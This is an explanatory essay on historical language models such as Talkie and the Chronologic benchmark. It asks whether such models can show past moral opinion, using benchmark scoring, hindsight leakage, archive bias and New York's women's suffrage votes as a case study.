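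The shift also extended to a period after Talkie's training data ends. Ratings of people 20 years ago fell by 0.38 points in the Talkie group and by 0.20 in the GPT-5.5 group. The paper describes this result as detectable in one place and as absent in another. The team suggests that people who lowered their rating for 1930 then adjusted their rating for the point between 1930 and now, which is possible. Some participants may also have guessed what the study was about, and the Talkie group had much more reason to guess than the GPT-5.5 group. Talkie participants knew they were talking to a 1930 model, got responses that most people now find offensive, and were then asked the same question about the past again.

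Participants who predicted Talkie's answers better did not change their minds more (r = 0.08). This is only weak evidence that they weren't learning from the details of its views, because nearly everyone predicted well. The average score was 4.27 out of 5, against 4.43 for people guessing GPT-5.5's answers. People seem able to predict a 1930 model almost as easily as a modern one, at least when they can try again after seeing a score.

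On balance, "persuaded" describes the participants better than "corrected", because they changed their view of a whole society after talking to a model whose answers had matched five of eight polls. Their new view may still be true. Mastroianni and Gilbert cite historical evidence that murder, slavery and conquest have declined over the last few centuries, and that evidence alone could lower a person's opinion of the past.

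An experiment could separate the two explanations. One group would talk to Talkie, another would talk to a modern model playing a crude caricature of 1930, and a third would read real poll results from 1936 to 1938. If the caricature changed people's minds as much as Talkie did, Talkie's accuracy would have had little to do with its effect.

Yakura and colleagues suggest using period models in schools and museums, where pupils could learn from the models' documented departures from the historical record. But the team hasn't published which three of its eight answers departed from the polls.

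### Four requirements

Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for experiments of this kind, and their own study meets them unevenly.

| Requirement | What researchers need to show | What the Talkie study offers |
|---|---|---|
| Historical grounding | Which texts lie behind the model, and how its views compare with outside evidence | A general description of the corpus, and the poll check |
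| Temporal integrity | That nothing later gets in through any part of the finished system | No published leak test of the system that participants used |
| Interaction specification | What participants saw, and how much of it was fixed in advance | Fixed reference answers, and a full account of how the team chose them |
| Comparative attribution | What the comparison group holds constant, and what it can't | The same questions and screens, but very different models |

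A complete test of the second requirement would have to cover the prompts and filters around the model as well as its training text, because participants reached Talkie through a moderated website. The third requirement is needed because researchers could create a contrast between past and present through their choice of questions and answers, then report it as a finding. The team describes its own choices in enough detail for readers to spot that risk in the twelve questions.

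The fourth is the hardest to meet because no two available models differ only in their cutoff. GPT-5.5 is also more capable than Talkie and writes in a different style, and only one group knew that its model came from the past. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of all these differences, as the team acknowledges. The team recommends repeating the study with Talkie's modern twin, though someone would first have to train the twin to hold a conversation.

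Yakura and colleagues also say that such experiments can't show what people in 1930 believed, or what would happen if someone today met a real person from that year. They call the model "a generative extension of what was written and preserved". They measured the effect only minutes after the conversation, so they don't know whether it lasts.

For later studies, they suggest training two models that start from Talkie and continue to 1950, one with texts about the Second World War and one without. People could question both and see where the answers differ. But nobody could check the second model's moral views, because there are no real views from a 1950 without the war to compare them with.

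The team also proposes training a model further on one person's writings up to a certain date and holding back the later ones. This would be much easier to check, because a model that had learned how that person thought should predict what they went on to write. For the views of a whole period, the team sees only aggregate sources such as polls as a possible check, and those cover only the questions pollsters asked.

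## Chronologic: testing whether a model writes as its period did

Researchers can check a model's moral answers against polls only from 1935 onward. For earlier years, most of the evidence is what people published. In September 2026, Underwood, Nelson, Wilkens and several colleagues released *Chronologic*, a benchmark of 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. It tests whether a model is faithful to the texts of its period, which is easier to establish than whether it is faithful to everyone who lived then.

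Each question describes its setting, such as the kind of text, its date, and the author's nationality or profession. One asks what an Indian nationalist historian would have written about Macaulay, the British politician who promoted English-language schooling in India in the 1830s. One wrong answer comes from a colonial report. Because that answer and the correct one are both old prose, a model can't choose between them just by knowing how old prose sounds, and must also connect an opinion with the sort of person who held it.

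One question, based on the 1903 religious periodical *The Theosophical Forum*, is what can be affirmed about the soul after death. The correct answer is that the personality withdraws into a germ inside the body, from which another body may grow. One wrong answer is that a person's character at the moment of death decides their eternal fate. The benchmark includes the same question for other religious texts, and some answers that are wrong for the theosophists are correct for those texts. This suits the study of moral views well because it doesn't assume that everyone in 1903 believed the same thing.

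The questions fall into three broad groups. Some ask for a clause missing from a passage, some ask the model to write a few sentences that could have appeared in the source, and some test knowledge and inference. A few in the last group have no answer. For instance, a question about a 1924 radio handbook asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, which didn't exist until the 1940s, so the right response is "insufficient information".

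### Comparing the likelihood of rival answers

Measuring how well a model predicts old prose can be a misleading test of whether it writes as its period did. Grigorian and Yaghoobian measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each next token, so lower is better. On their Victorian texts, the Victorian model TimeCapsule scored 37.59 and GPT-2, a small modern model, scored 68.83. But Mistral-7B, a larger modern model, predicted the texts best, with a score of 16.50, even though its training text is full of later knowledge.

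*Chronologic* avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question. The program measures the average likelihood per token of the true answer and of each rival, and counts the model as right if a true answer scores highest. In an invented example, a large modern model gives the true answer an average log-likelihood of −2.9 and a modern-sounding rival −2.6, while a period model gives them −3.3 and −3.8. The modern model gives both answers a higher likelihood, but only the period model ranks the true answer first.

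The benchmark also reports a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and the correct ones. If a model gives a true answer a probability of 0.7, the squared gap for that answer is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and a model can score badly by being too confident as well as by being wrong.

Talkie's base model came first in every category. On the questions that ask for a composed passage, it ranked a true answer highest 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for its modern twin. The twin differs only in its training text, so that text must explain the gap. Greater size didn't make up for training on modern text. Qwen 2.5, which has 72 billion weights, scored 8.8%, worse than picking at random from the five to eight answers given.

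Style probably explains much of Talkie's lead. These answers are long, so phrasing strongly affects their likelihood, and modern language models wrote many of the wrong ones. In the group's analysis of errors, machine-written wrong answers beat the correct answer 55% of the time when a question included one, while passages from other real sources did so 37% of the time. A period model may assign low likelihood to the machine-written answers because their phrasing is too modern, even if it has learned nothing about who believed what.

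Denials of the true answer won only 17% of the time. That looks encouraging, since word vectors can barely separate a claim from its denial, but some of the denials may have lost because they are very odd sentences. In a 1910 passage about trade with Argentina, the original clause says French trade will flourish "wherever there are women and luxury", while the denial says it withers wherever there are "scarcity and simplicity", which few people would have had any reason to write. A better test would use two natural sentences that disagree, such as one by a bishop and one by a freethinker on divorce.

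### Marking what a model writes

In the other scoring method, the model writes its own answer and a second language model judges it. For 520 of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the new answer with the real one without being told which is which. The new answer passes if the judge prefers it or calls a tie. Underwood's group checked the judge on answers whose quality they already knew. The judge accepted wrong answers 2.7% of the time and rejected valid ones 4.2% of the time.

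The remaining 346 questions, including all those that ask for a composed passage, rarely have a clear line between right and wrong. For these the group uses a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of paired contests into a scale, much as chess ratings do. Each answer i has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that the judge prefers it to answer j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

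The judge, here Claude Sonnet 5, first compares every pair of prepared answers in both orders. The program holds the resulting strengths constant, then compares each new answer with all the prepared ones.

One of these questions concerns J. G. Barnard, an American army engineer who wrote in 1861 about the guns of coastal forts. The question is whether rifled guns would replace the large smooth-bore guns then in use. GPT-4o's answer was near the middle of the scale.

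| Answer | Strength θ |
|---|---|
| Real passage by Barnard | 4.33 |
| Another real passage by Barnard | 1.40 |
| Paragraph written by Claude Opus 5 | 1.34 |
| Paragraph written by Gemini 3.6 Flash | −1.61 |
| GPT-4o's answer | −1.65 |
| Passage from a text of 1873 | −2.33 |
| Passage from a text of 1864 | −3.12 |

Barnard's second passage scores 1.40 and GPT-4o's answer scores −1.65, a difference of 3.05. The judge should therefore prefer Barnard about 95% of the time, since 1 / (1 + e^(−3.05)) ≈ 0.95. It should prefer GPT-4o's answer to the passage from 1873 about 66% of the time. Claude's paragraph scores almost the same as one of the real ones, and the human editors gave it half credit because they thought it summarized Barnard's whole argument only slightly too neatly.

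To get a mark, the program subtracts the average strength of the real answers from the strength of the new one. For GPT-4o this gives Δ = −1.65 − 2.87 = −4.52. The mark is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bΔ)))

where b comes from comparisons between answers of known quality. The group set a so that an answer as strong as the average real passage gets 0.9. GPT-4o got 0.16.

Without that adjustment, an average real passage would have scored between 0.33 and 0.65. The absolute scores are therefore partly a convention, and a model's score for composing passages should be read against a ceiling of about 90, not 100. The ranking of the models is more meaningful. Six people judged 90 pairs of answers, with two people judging each pair, and the two agreed 66.7% of the time. The scale's scores matched their judgments 68.9% of the time. Both figures are low, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many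 close pairs.

### Good at recognising, poor at writing

When the models wrote their own answers, the ranking changed completely.

| Model | Missing clauses | Composed passages | Knowledge and inference | Date fidelity | Average error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 | 30.2 |
| Talkie, conversational | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 |
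| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 6.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 |

The group estimates that every 10 points of difference between two models' scores on composed passages adds 5 percentage points to the chance that a human reader prefers the higher scorer. If that holds for a gap as wide as the one between GPT-5.6 and Talkie, a reader would choose GPT-5.6's passage about 69% of the time.

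The questions are complicated, and even Talkie's conversational version has trouble following them, as its score of 6.3 for missing clauses suggests. The base model scores 1.5, though it leads when it only has to rank answers. Talkie's low scores therefore don't show that it learned little about the period from its corpus. Talkie still composes better passages than GPT-4o, a leading commercial model in 2024.

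The last two columns concern style. Underwood's group uses an example from medicine to show that style can change meaning. An 1888 textbook has the sentence "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." A modern model's version begins "The primary driver of blood flow". Every word of that phrase existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960 and, unlike "real cause", leaves room for other causes. Moral vocabulary must contain many differences like this, and readers could easily miss them.

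To measure them, the group trained a program on 66,000 dated passages to estimate when a text was written. The program is typically off by about 17 years even on real passages, so the benchmark doesn't use its estimates directly. It ranks the error on each answer among the errors on real passages of similar length, published within ten years of the target date. If a model's style were perfect, these ranks would spread evenly from 0 to 1. The score is

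date fidelity = 100 × (1 − max(0, W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀))

where W is the distance between the actual spread and an even one, and W₀ is the distance that real passages show by chance. If every answer looked more modern than all the real passages, W would be 0.5 and the score 0.

GPT-4o comes close to that, with answers that look 79 years too modern on average. Answers from Talkie's conversational version look about 13 years too modern. GPT-6 Astra matches a date better than Talkie does, although most of its training text is modern.

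A small amount of fine-tuning can also produce a good date score. The group fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 340 sample exchanges from period books, and its date fidelity rose from 65.8 to 98.9. Its composed passages improved too, but its score for missing clauses fell from 65.6 to 38.9. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* had also found that fine-tuning produced convincing style but less convincing content.

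In another experiment, the group gave GPT-5.4 the right questions but shuffled the descriptions of the social settings. Its scores fell by 6 points on missing clauses, 7 on knowledge and 14 on composed passages. So the model uses the social setting, especially for composed passages, where the setting matters most. But it still scored 54.3 on composed passages with the wrong setting, well above GPT-4.1 with the right one. Much of the score must therefore come from clues in the question and general writing skill.

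### What a high score would allow

Researchers could use a model that did well on likelihood to study how norms varied. Underwood's group suggests taking a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how the probability the model assigns to it changes with the stated date, country or genre. This might show that novels treated as normal some behaviour that conduct books still condemned.

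Such a study would have to separate the advice from its wording. In an invented example, a warning against dining alone with a gentleman has an average log-likelihood of −3.0 when the setting is a conduct book and −3.5 when it is a novel. A neutral sentence from the same conduct book, about laying a table, falls from −2.8 to −3.2. That drop of 0.4 reflects the change of genre, so only 0.1 of the warning's 0.5 drop could be due to its advice. Even then, a novelist might mention the rule to mock it.

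The group says that no model scored well enough to provide a firm basis for the experiment. Talkie scored 24.9% on the hardest questions, which means it ranked a wrong answer first on about three out of four of them.

High marks for free answers support a much weaker conclusion, that a model can produce one suitable reply, perhaps after long reasoning. That may be enough for a chatbot that students talk to, but it doesn't show that the model gives sensible probabilities to the other things people might have said. If GPT-5.6 writes a convincing objection to divorce in the voice of an 1880 clergyman, a historian still doesn't know whether nine in ten clergymen would have agreed or only five.

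### When a model overdoes the past

Underwood's group also noticed a fault in the answers that the marks don't reflect. Recent models exaggerate how far old prose departs from present-day norms. Their nineteenth-century characters say "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels of the period wouldn't have, and women may become excessively pious. Victorian critics complained of something similar. In 1888 Archibald Ballantyne coined "Wardour Street English" for sham-antique writing, after a London street where dealers sold old furniture and imitations of it.

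This is a serious fault for moral history. Suppose 30% of the women in novels of 1880 appeal to religion when they face a moral choice, 10% do so in novels today, and a model puts the 1880 figure at 70%. A historian relying on the model would find a fall of 60 points when the real fall was 20. Hindsight usually has the opposite effect, making people of the past sound too modern. The two errors don't necessarily cancel out, because a model could exaggerate a woman's piety and still give her a modern view of marriage.

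The group doesn't say how common the caricatures are, but in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured a similar distortion in simulations of living people. They gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents and compared the models' answers with the respondents'. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. The models exaggerated differences between groups on nearly every question, and the larger ones were no better than the smallest.

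A description such as "an Anglican clergyman writing in 1880" may well invite the same treatment. The judge in *Chronologic* might even reward a stereotype, because it picks the answer that best fits the stated setting, and a stereotypical clergyman can fit better than an unusual real one. Including real passages in the comparison reduces this risk somewhat, but only if the judge allows for real people often being untypical.

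### Whether hindsight helps

Most builders of period models, including Göttlich and colleagues, treat later knowledge as contamination. Underwood's group suggests that the first plausible chatbots of the past may instead come from models that reason more about how their own period differs from the one they describe.

The group draws on Hans-Georg Gadamer, the German philosopher who published *Truth and Method* in 1960. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans-Georg Gadamer*, he rejected the idea that historians should reconstruct an author's inner experience, an aim he associated with Leopold von Ranke, among others. Ranke-4B is named after Ranke. Gadamer thought readers always start from the assumptions of their own time. Those assumptions let them find meaning in an old text, which can then lead them to revise the assumptions. He called this a "fusion of horizons", a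 horizon being the wider context in which something makes sense to a person. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Fruitful distance*, he calls distance in time "a positive and productive condition enabling understanding".

Some evidence supports applying this to models. When reasoning models had to choose between their own failed answer and the real one, they picked the real one 71% to 84% of the time. They can evidently recognise faults that they didn't avoid while writing, so more self-criticism might remove some of them. In an informal test, Claude Opus 5 was given four sentences about sleeves, supposedly all from American ladies' magazines of the 1870s, and correctly identified the two that weren't. One was machine-written and described a sleeve without naming any fabric. The other was genuine but about forty years too early, and Claude pointed out that by the 1870s "pelisse" was a word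 for historical costume.

Some anachronisms are also hard to see without hindsight. The editors marked down Gemini's paragraph on coastal guns for being too sure that rifled guns would win. A reader needs some knowledge of the outcome to notice that a writer in 1861 shouldn't have been so sure, but the same knowledge presumably caused Gemini's mistake.

The best evidence against the idea that models can set their knowledge aside when told to comes from forecasting. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models more than 470 yes-or-no questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only what was known before 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training ended and some after. If the models could set their knowledge aside, they would have forecast both kinds equally well, but the instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier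 scores.

The later events weren't simply harder to predict. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 answered the same questions about late 2024, which fell within DeepSeek's training period but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although they forecast events after both training periods about equally well.

The models trained specifically to reason kept later events out of their written reasoning 98.8% of the time, but their answers still benefited from hindsight, and their remaining gap was larger than that of the other models (0.097 against 0.067). The instruction closed only 33% of the gap for politics, compared with 91% for business. Li and colleagues suggest that heavily reported events are harder to suppress. If so, the abolition of slavery and votes for women may be among the hardest.

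The results of prompting tests are more mixed, and the kind of reflection seems to matter more than the amount. Reasoning helped in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* but often hurt in the work of Asai and colleagues, where a brief reminder of the cutoff did better.

Gadamer was also writing about how people understand the past, not how to supply evidence about it. A historian who knows how the suffrage campaign ended can ask better questions about a speech from 1890. A simulated voter of 1890 with the same knowledge provides worse evidence, because it may give the winning side better arguments than most people had heard at the time. Reading an old text can also change a person's assumptions, but a conversation doesn't change a model's weights. Hindsight may therefore help a classroom chatbot sound right, but a model without it is still better for measuring what people thought.

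### Published writers and machine judges

*Chronologic*'s 187 sources are all published texts, so they come disproportionately from the elite. About two-thirds of its questions concern the years from 1881 to 1930. Jürgen Habermas saw a conservative tendency in Gadamer's trust in tradition and authority. *Chronologic* deserves some of the same suspicion, because it rewards a model for writing like the people whose books libraries kept.

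Language models also do nearly all the marking. The judges are Claude models, so the group left Anthropic's models out of the comparison because assessing them would require a different judge. Talkie may have a slight advantage, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rated its replies during post-training. Nobody has measured how well people would do on the questions. The group doesn't consider human performance a natural target, because people aren't normally expected to imitate hundreds of past writers.

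The benchmark's biggest gap for moral history is that it doesn't measure moral opinion as such. Questions about the soul or a character's temper may touch on it, but they have no separate score. A moral version with the same design could take statements about divorce from a bishop, a lawyer and a campaigner for women's rights, all published in the same year, and test whether a model matches each statement to its author. Even a perfect score wouldn't show how many people agreed with the bishop. Underwood's group acknowledges that representing people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different benchmark, which would be very hard to build.

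## Women's suffrage: from surviving texts to what people believed

A model could get a perfect score on *Chronologic* and still mislead a historian about what most people thought. Women's suffrage shows how this can happen. New Yorkers published a great deal about it, and the state's men voted on it in 1915 and 1917. Those votes are evidence of opinion from outside the texts.

The computational linguist Thierry Poibeau thinks historical language models capture surviving archives, not past minds. In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, he therefore proposes a "validity ladder" that separates claims about texts, discourse and populations, so that evidence for a modest claim isn't mistaken for evidence of a bolder one. Historians can use the ladder to sort the conclusions they might draw.

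The table applies the ladder to a hypothetical model trained on all the digitised English print from New York up to October 1915. The claims in the table are invented for illustration.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | In these texts, objections to suffrage usually mention the home | Texts from the same collection that the model hasn't seen |
| Discursive | People who opposed suffrage in public argued mostly about the home | Speeches, leaflets and newspapers from outside the collection, in every language people argued in |
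| Population-level | Most New Yorkers thought voting would take women away from the home | Votes, petitions or other traces of people who published nothing |

### What the print could show

The model would be most reliable on the textual claim, because a researcher could test it on held-out pages. But a mention of the home wouldn't show which side a writer was on. After New York's women won the vote in 1917, the Yiddish daily *Forverts* offered $25 for the best essay by a woman on the victory. According to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Froyen Interesen* (2020), the published essays were full of replies to the old objection that women voters would neglect their homes and children. If a model learned to link "suffrage" with "neglect" from these essays, it would be learning the link from women who were delighted with the result.

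The sources for the discursive claim are rich. Kroeger (2017) describes how the *New York Times* gave six full pages on 14 February 1915 to letters from major figures on both sides. A model trained on such pages should learn which arguments people used and how others replied. It might also help a historian guess how a clergyman would have answered a suffragist's point about taxes, and then look for a real clergyman who answered that way.

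But the balance of those pages reflects an editor's decision. An editor who wants a fair debate prints about as many letters from each side, whether the public is split evenly or nine to one. Coverage also depends on skill at publicity. The Gotham Center's *Two Jewish Society Sisters Go At It Over the Vote* credits New York's suffragists with knowing how to get their stories into the newspapers, and they staged huge parades and 24-hour speeches. These events produced columns of text, but men who quietly disapproved left no such record. Yet *Suffragists and Suffragettes* (Wallace, 2017) says it remained an open question whether most of the city's men would vote yes in 1915.

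### Two votes, two years apart

New York's male voters rejected women's suffrage in 1915 and approved it in 1917, according to Ballotpedia's *New York Amendment 2, Women's Suffrage Measure (1915)* and *New York Amendment 1, Women's Suffrage Measure (1917)*.

| Referendum | Yes | No | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 November 1915 | 553,348 | 748,332 | 42.5% |
| 6 November 1917 | 703,129 | 600,776 | 53.9% |

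This change would be very hard to detect with a historical language model. Suppose one model's corpus has equal amounts of text from each of the fifty years up to 1915, and a second model's corpus adds the same amount for each of the next two years. The new text makes up 2/52 of the second corpus, or about 4%. Even if support in print rose by the same 11 points as the vote, support across the whole corpus would rise by less than half a point. A researcher could put the date in the question to get answers that reflect the newer text, but this seems unlikely to work well, given Talkie's errors about what year it is.

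The votes are also an imperfect record of belief. New York Heritage's *Winning the Vote in New York State* says that suffragists realised after their defeat that many men had skipped the question, so they set out to canvass every household. Yet the total vote on the question rose by only 2,225, while the yes vote rose by nearly 150,000. These totals could have resulted mostly from men changing their minds, or from new voters replacing opponents who stayed at home.

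Politics also affected the result. Tammany Hall, the Democratic organisation that dominated New York City, dropped its opposition before the second vote, and suffragists won goodwill through war work. In 1915 suffrage had shared the ballot with an unpopular measure about a constitutional convention, according to Daily Suffragist's *Losing New York, 1915*. A man could vote yes because his party had stopped opposing suffrage, without having changed his view of women.

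Only men could vote in the 1917 referendum. If those who voted were typical of all men, and women made up half the adult population, then 27% of adults were men who supported suffrage. Total support could have been anywhere from 27%, if every woman was opposed, to 77%, if every woman was in favour. Neither extreme is plausible, but the referendum alone can't narrow the range.

The best evidence of what women believed is a petition. In 1915 people had argued over the suffragists' claim that a million New York women wanted the vote. In October 1917 the suffragists paraded petitions with the names of 1,035,000 women of voting age, according to Ms. Magazine's *Today in Feminist History* (2019). The signers were a much wider group than the women who wrote for newspapers. But to turn the count into a percentage, a historian would need to know how many women refused to sign, and how many signed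 only so that the canvasser would leave. Opponents collected names too, and the National Women's History Museum's *Petition from the Women Voters Anti-Suffrage Party of New York* reproduces a petition they sent to the United States Senate in 1917.

### How opinions drop out of the record

Between these people and the imaginary model stand several filters, and suffrage gives examples of each.

Illiteracy skews the surviving texts less here than it would for ancient Rome, since most New Yorkers in 1915 could read and write some language. But presumably very few of the million women who signed the 1917 petition ever published anything about suffrage.

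Getting into print took connections, and the opponents of suffrage had many. The National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts* describes a committee of thirteen Boston women, founded in 1882, whose husbands included state representatives, professors, lawyers and businessmen. Its members wrote pamphlets and newspaper articles, and male legislators read out their petitions. From 1890 they published *The Remonstrance*, which circulated nationally for thirty years. A Boston laundress who shared their opinions had no such outlet. The *Forverts* contest gave working-class women who supported suffrage a rare chance to publish their views. One essayist, Eyde Val, asked whether Jewish men had behaved any differently at home after becoming citizens.

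Petitions and leaflets often don't survive. Many of the antislavery petitions that American women sent to Congress before the Civil War are missing, so historians can only estimate how many women signed.

Other texts survive, but nobody seems to have digitised them. The National Park Service's notes cite sixty numbered anti-suffrage leaflets from 1884 to 1904, which are listed in the Boston Athenaeum's card catalogue and "not online". The same notes link to digital copies of a letter by Clara Leonard and a speech by Kate Gannett Wells, both prominent opponents. A model could therefore be trained on texts by the best-known opponents but not on the leaflets their organisation handed out.

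Newspapers have the same problem on a much larger scale. The British Newspaper Archive had more than 37 million pages in 2020, only about 6% of the estimated total according to *Contextualizing Victorian Newspapers* (2020). Nobody drew those pages at random. A random sample of that size would be ample, since pollsters manage with a far smaller fraction of the population. The same paper says it has been difficult, if not impossible, to establish how such digital samples relate to everything that was printed. *Bias and representativeness in digitized newspaper collections* (Beelen, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) proposes an "environmental scan" to look for hidden biases in digitised provincial papers. New York's papers would need something similar before anyone treated the imaginary model's corpus as typical.

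*Chronologic* notes that the supply of training text peaks in the decades before 1931, because copyright makes most later books unavailable. This hardly affects the supply of texts printed in 1915, but it excludes most of the later memoirs and interviews in which women who had published nothing in 1915 described what they had thought at the time.

Developers may be tempted to extend a corpus to 1930, as Talkie's did. By then, women had been voting across the United States for ten years, and suffragists had written histories of their victory. Carrie Chapman Catt, who led the New York campaign, published *Woman Suffrage and Politics* with Nettie Rogers Shuler in 1923. Such a book predates the model's cutoff, but it would bring hindsight to a question about 1915.

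Finally, an English-only corpus like Talkie's omits the foreign-language press. In the mid-1920s the United States had about 1,500 foreign-language newspapers and magazines with a combined circulation of about 8 million, according to *The Yiddish Press*. The omission matters a lot in New York. By the Jewish Women's Archive's figures, an estimated 76% to 93% of voters in city districts with large Jewish populations supported suffrage in 1917, and by the 1920s the Yiddish newspaper *Forverts* had more readers than the *New York Times*. This is one of the easier gaps to fill, because the National Library of Israel and Tel Aviv University have put old issues of *Forverts* online.

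*Time Machine Experiments* warns that such biases can compound from one stage to the next, but knowing that a corpus is elitist doesn't tell a historian whether it overstates or understates New York's support for suffrage. Leaving out the Yiddish press makes the city look more hostile, because it removes a community that strongly supported votes for women. The suffragists' talent for publicity makes the city look more supportive, and wealthy families paid for propaganda on both sides.

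### Reweighting, and when it makes things worse

Varnum and his colleagues suggested correcting for the elite bias by reweighting, as pollsters do when too many graduates answer a survey. If s is the share of a group that supports suffrage and w is the group's weight, overall support is

support = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂

In an invented example, 80% of the surviving text comes from a wealthy group in which 30% support suffrage. The other 20% comes from everyone else, of whom 60% support it. The archive as a whole shows

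0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 36%

But the wealthy group is only 10% of the population. With the right weights, support is

0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 57%

So the archive shows a clear defeat for suffrage where there was really a majority in favour, and reweighting fixes the error completely.

It does so only if the people who wrote were typical of their own group. Suppose just 2% of the larger group wrote anything that survives. Of these writers, 60% supported suffrage, perhaps because a woman who writes to a newspaper already believes that women should speak in public. Of the other 98%, only 40% supported it. Support in the group is then 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.40, or about 40%, and in the whole population it is

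0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.404 = 39%

Reweighting the raw archive raised the estimate from 36% to 57% and increased its error from 3 points to 18, because it gave a great deal of extra weight to a few unusual people.

In 1895 Massachusetts held a non-binding referendum on whether women should vote in town and city elections. Women could take part if they had registered to vote for school committees. More than 96% of the women who voted said yes, according to the Acton Historical Society's *Acton Women's 1895 Vote* (2016), but very few eligible women voted. In the town of Acton, 21 women registered and 20 voted. Men rejected the proposal by about two to one. Ballotpedia's *1895 ballot measures* gives the combined result as 37% in favour.

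Both sides claimed the result, and no weighting of the votes can show which side was right. Women cast only a small fraction of the votes, so a pollster would reweight to give each sex half. With about 33% of men and 96% of women in favour, that would put support for suffrage at about 65%. But opponents had asked women to stay away from the polls, and declared that their silence should count as "opposition or indifference". Some women stayed at home for that reason, while others didn't care, or would have voted yes but never registered.

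There is a simple way to see how much the silent could matter. If a share r of a group spoke and a share p of the speakers were in favour, true support lies between

rp and rp + (1 − r)

Of those who voted, 96% were in favour. If 5% voted, support among everyone who could vote might have been anywhere from 5% to almost 100%. If 90% had voted, the range would be 86% to 96%. For most moral questions of the past, far fewer than 5% of people left a text.

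Women who opposed suffrage held beliefs that discouraged them from speaking publicly. The National Park Service reports that before 1902 they mostly hired men to speak for them at legislative hearings. Wells told one such hearing that anti-suffrage women had never wanted to come before the public. Public records will therefore under-represent women who believe that women should keep out of public life.

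Varnum also suggested, in an interview with Scientific American, using what psychologists know about how social class affects people today. For suffrage, this could easily introduce errors. In Massachusetts the leading opponents came from the richest and best-educated families in Boston, while in New York some of the strongest support came from immigrant districts. A correction based on present-day class differences might add opposition among the poor where there had been support. His third idea, to compare the model with other historical records, is sounder, though it depends on those records existing.

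Reweighting is also harder with a model than with a survey, because a survey records who gave each answer. A researcher has to prompt the model for the views of a group, such as laundresses, and the output may reflect only what other people wrote about them.

### Opinions that bunch together

A model might get the average view right and still misrepresent how people differed. Neuman and Coleman (2026), in *The Third Ambition*, describe a study by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated survey answers closely resembled real ones on average but tended to vary less. *Chronologic* cites Bisbee's group, and Boelaert and colleagues' *Machine bias*, for the related worry that compressing many documents into one model smooths out the differences between them. Similarly, *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that the social norms GPT-4 generates are less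 specific to particular cultures than those of real populations.

Part of the narrowing can come from the way a program picks its words. Most chatbots have a setting called temperature, written T, which controls how strongly the program favours likely words. If a word's original probability is p, its new probability is

p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum covers all the candidate words. Suppose a model has learned the 1915 result perfectly and gives "yes" a probability of 42.5% and "no" 57.5%. At a temperature of 1 it answers in those proportions. At 0.5 the share of yes answers falls to 35%, and at 0.25 it falls to 23%. If the program always picks the likelier word, every simulated New Yorker opposes suffrage. A researcher could turn a fairly close vote into a unanimous one without touching the model's training.

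Post-training can narrow the range of views further. Neuman and Coleman cite research in which it made models more conformist and polite and suppressed minority views. They recommend models trained to follow instructions but with little training in what they may say. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* suggests that base models may sometimes be preferable.

A single average would hide large differences within New York's suffrage votes. In 1915 all five boroughs of New York City voted no, and the New York Public Library notes that only four of the city's assembly districts voted yes. In 1917 the city approved suffrage by 103,863 votes, while the rest of the state rejected it by 1,570, according to a bookseller's note on ABAA, the site of an American antiquarian booksellers' association. A model that gave 54% support whether it was playing a tailor on the Lower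 East Side or a farmer near Buffalo would match the statewide result in 1917 but miss the local differences that a historian of the campaign would want to explain.

### Models as a condensate

Neuman and Coleman are much more hopeful than Poibeau. For them, studying human culture with language models as scientific instruments is a third ambition for AI, after making work more productive and keeping AI systems in line with human values. They call a trained model a "condensate", a compressed version of the patterns in an enormous number of texts. Nobody can observe the condensate directly, so researchers ask it questions and study the answers, much as they would with a survey.

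The most useful part of Neuman and Coleman's proposal is comparing models trained on different texts, because differences in their responses may reveal differences in the texts. Coleman and others have trained separate models on the writings of five world religions, with 100 million tokens from an online archive of sacred texts. Neuman and Coleman also suggest leaving one kind of writing out of the training data to see which arguments weaken. For suffrage, a researcher could train one model with religious periodicals and one without, then compare the probability each assigns to the claim that God meant women for the home. If the probability barely changed, the argument must also have appeared in secular print.

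They would trust a result only if it held up under changes in wording and agreed with other evidence on direction or order, though not necessarily on size. Even then, they would treat it as a hypothesis for further research. They list Varnum's proposal as promising work and describe it as recovering the values that "dominated written discourse" in a period.

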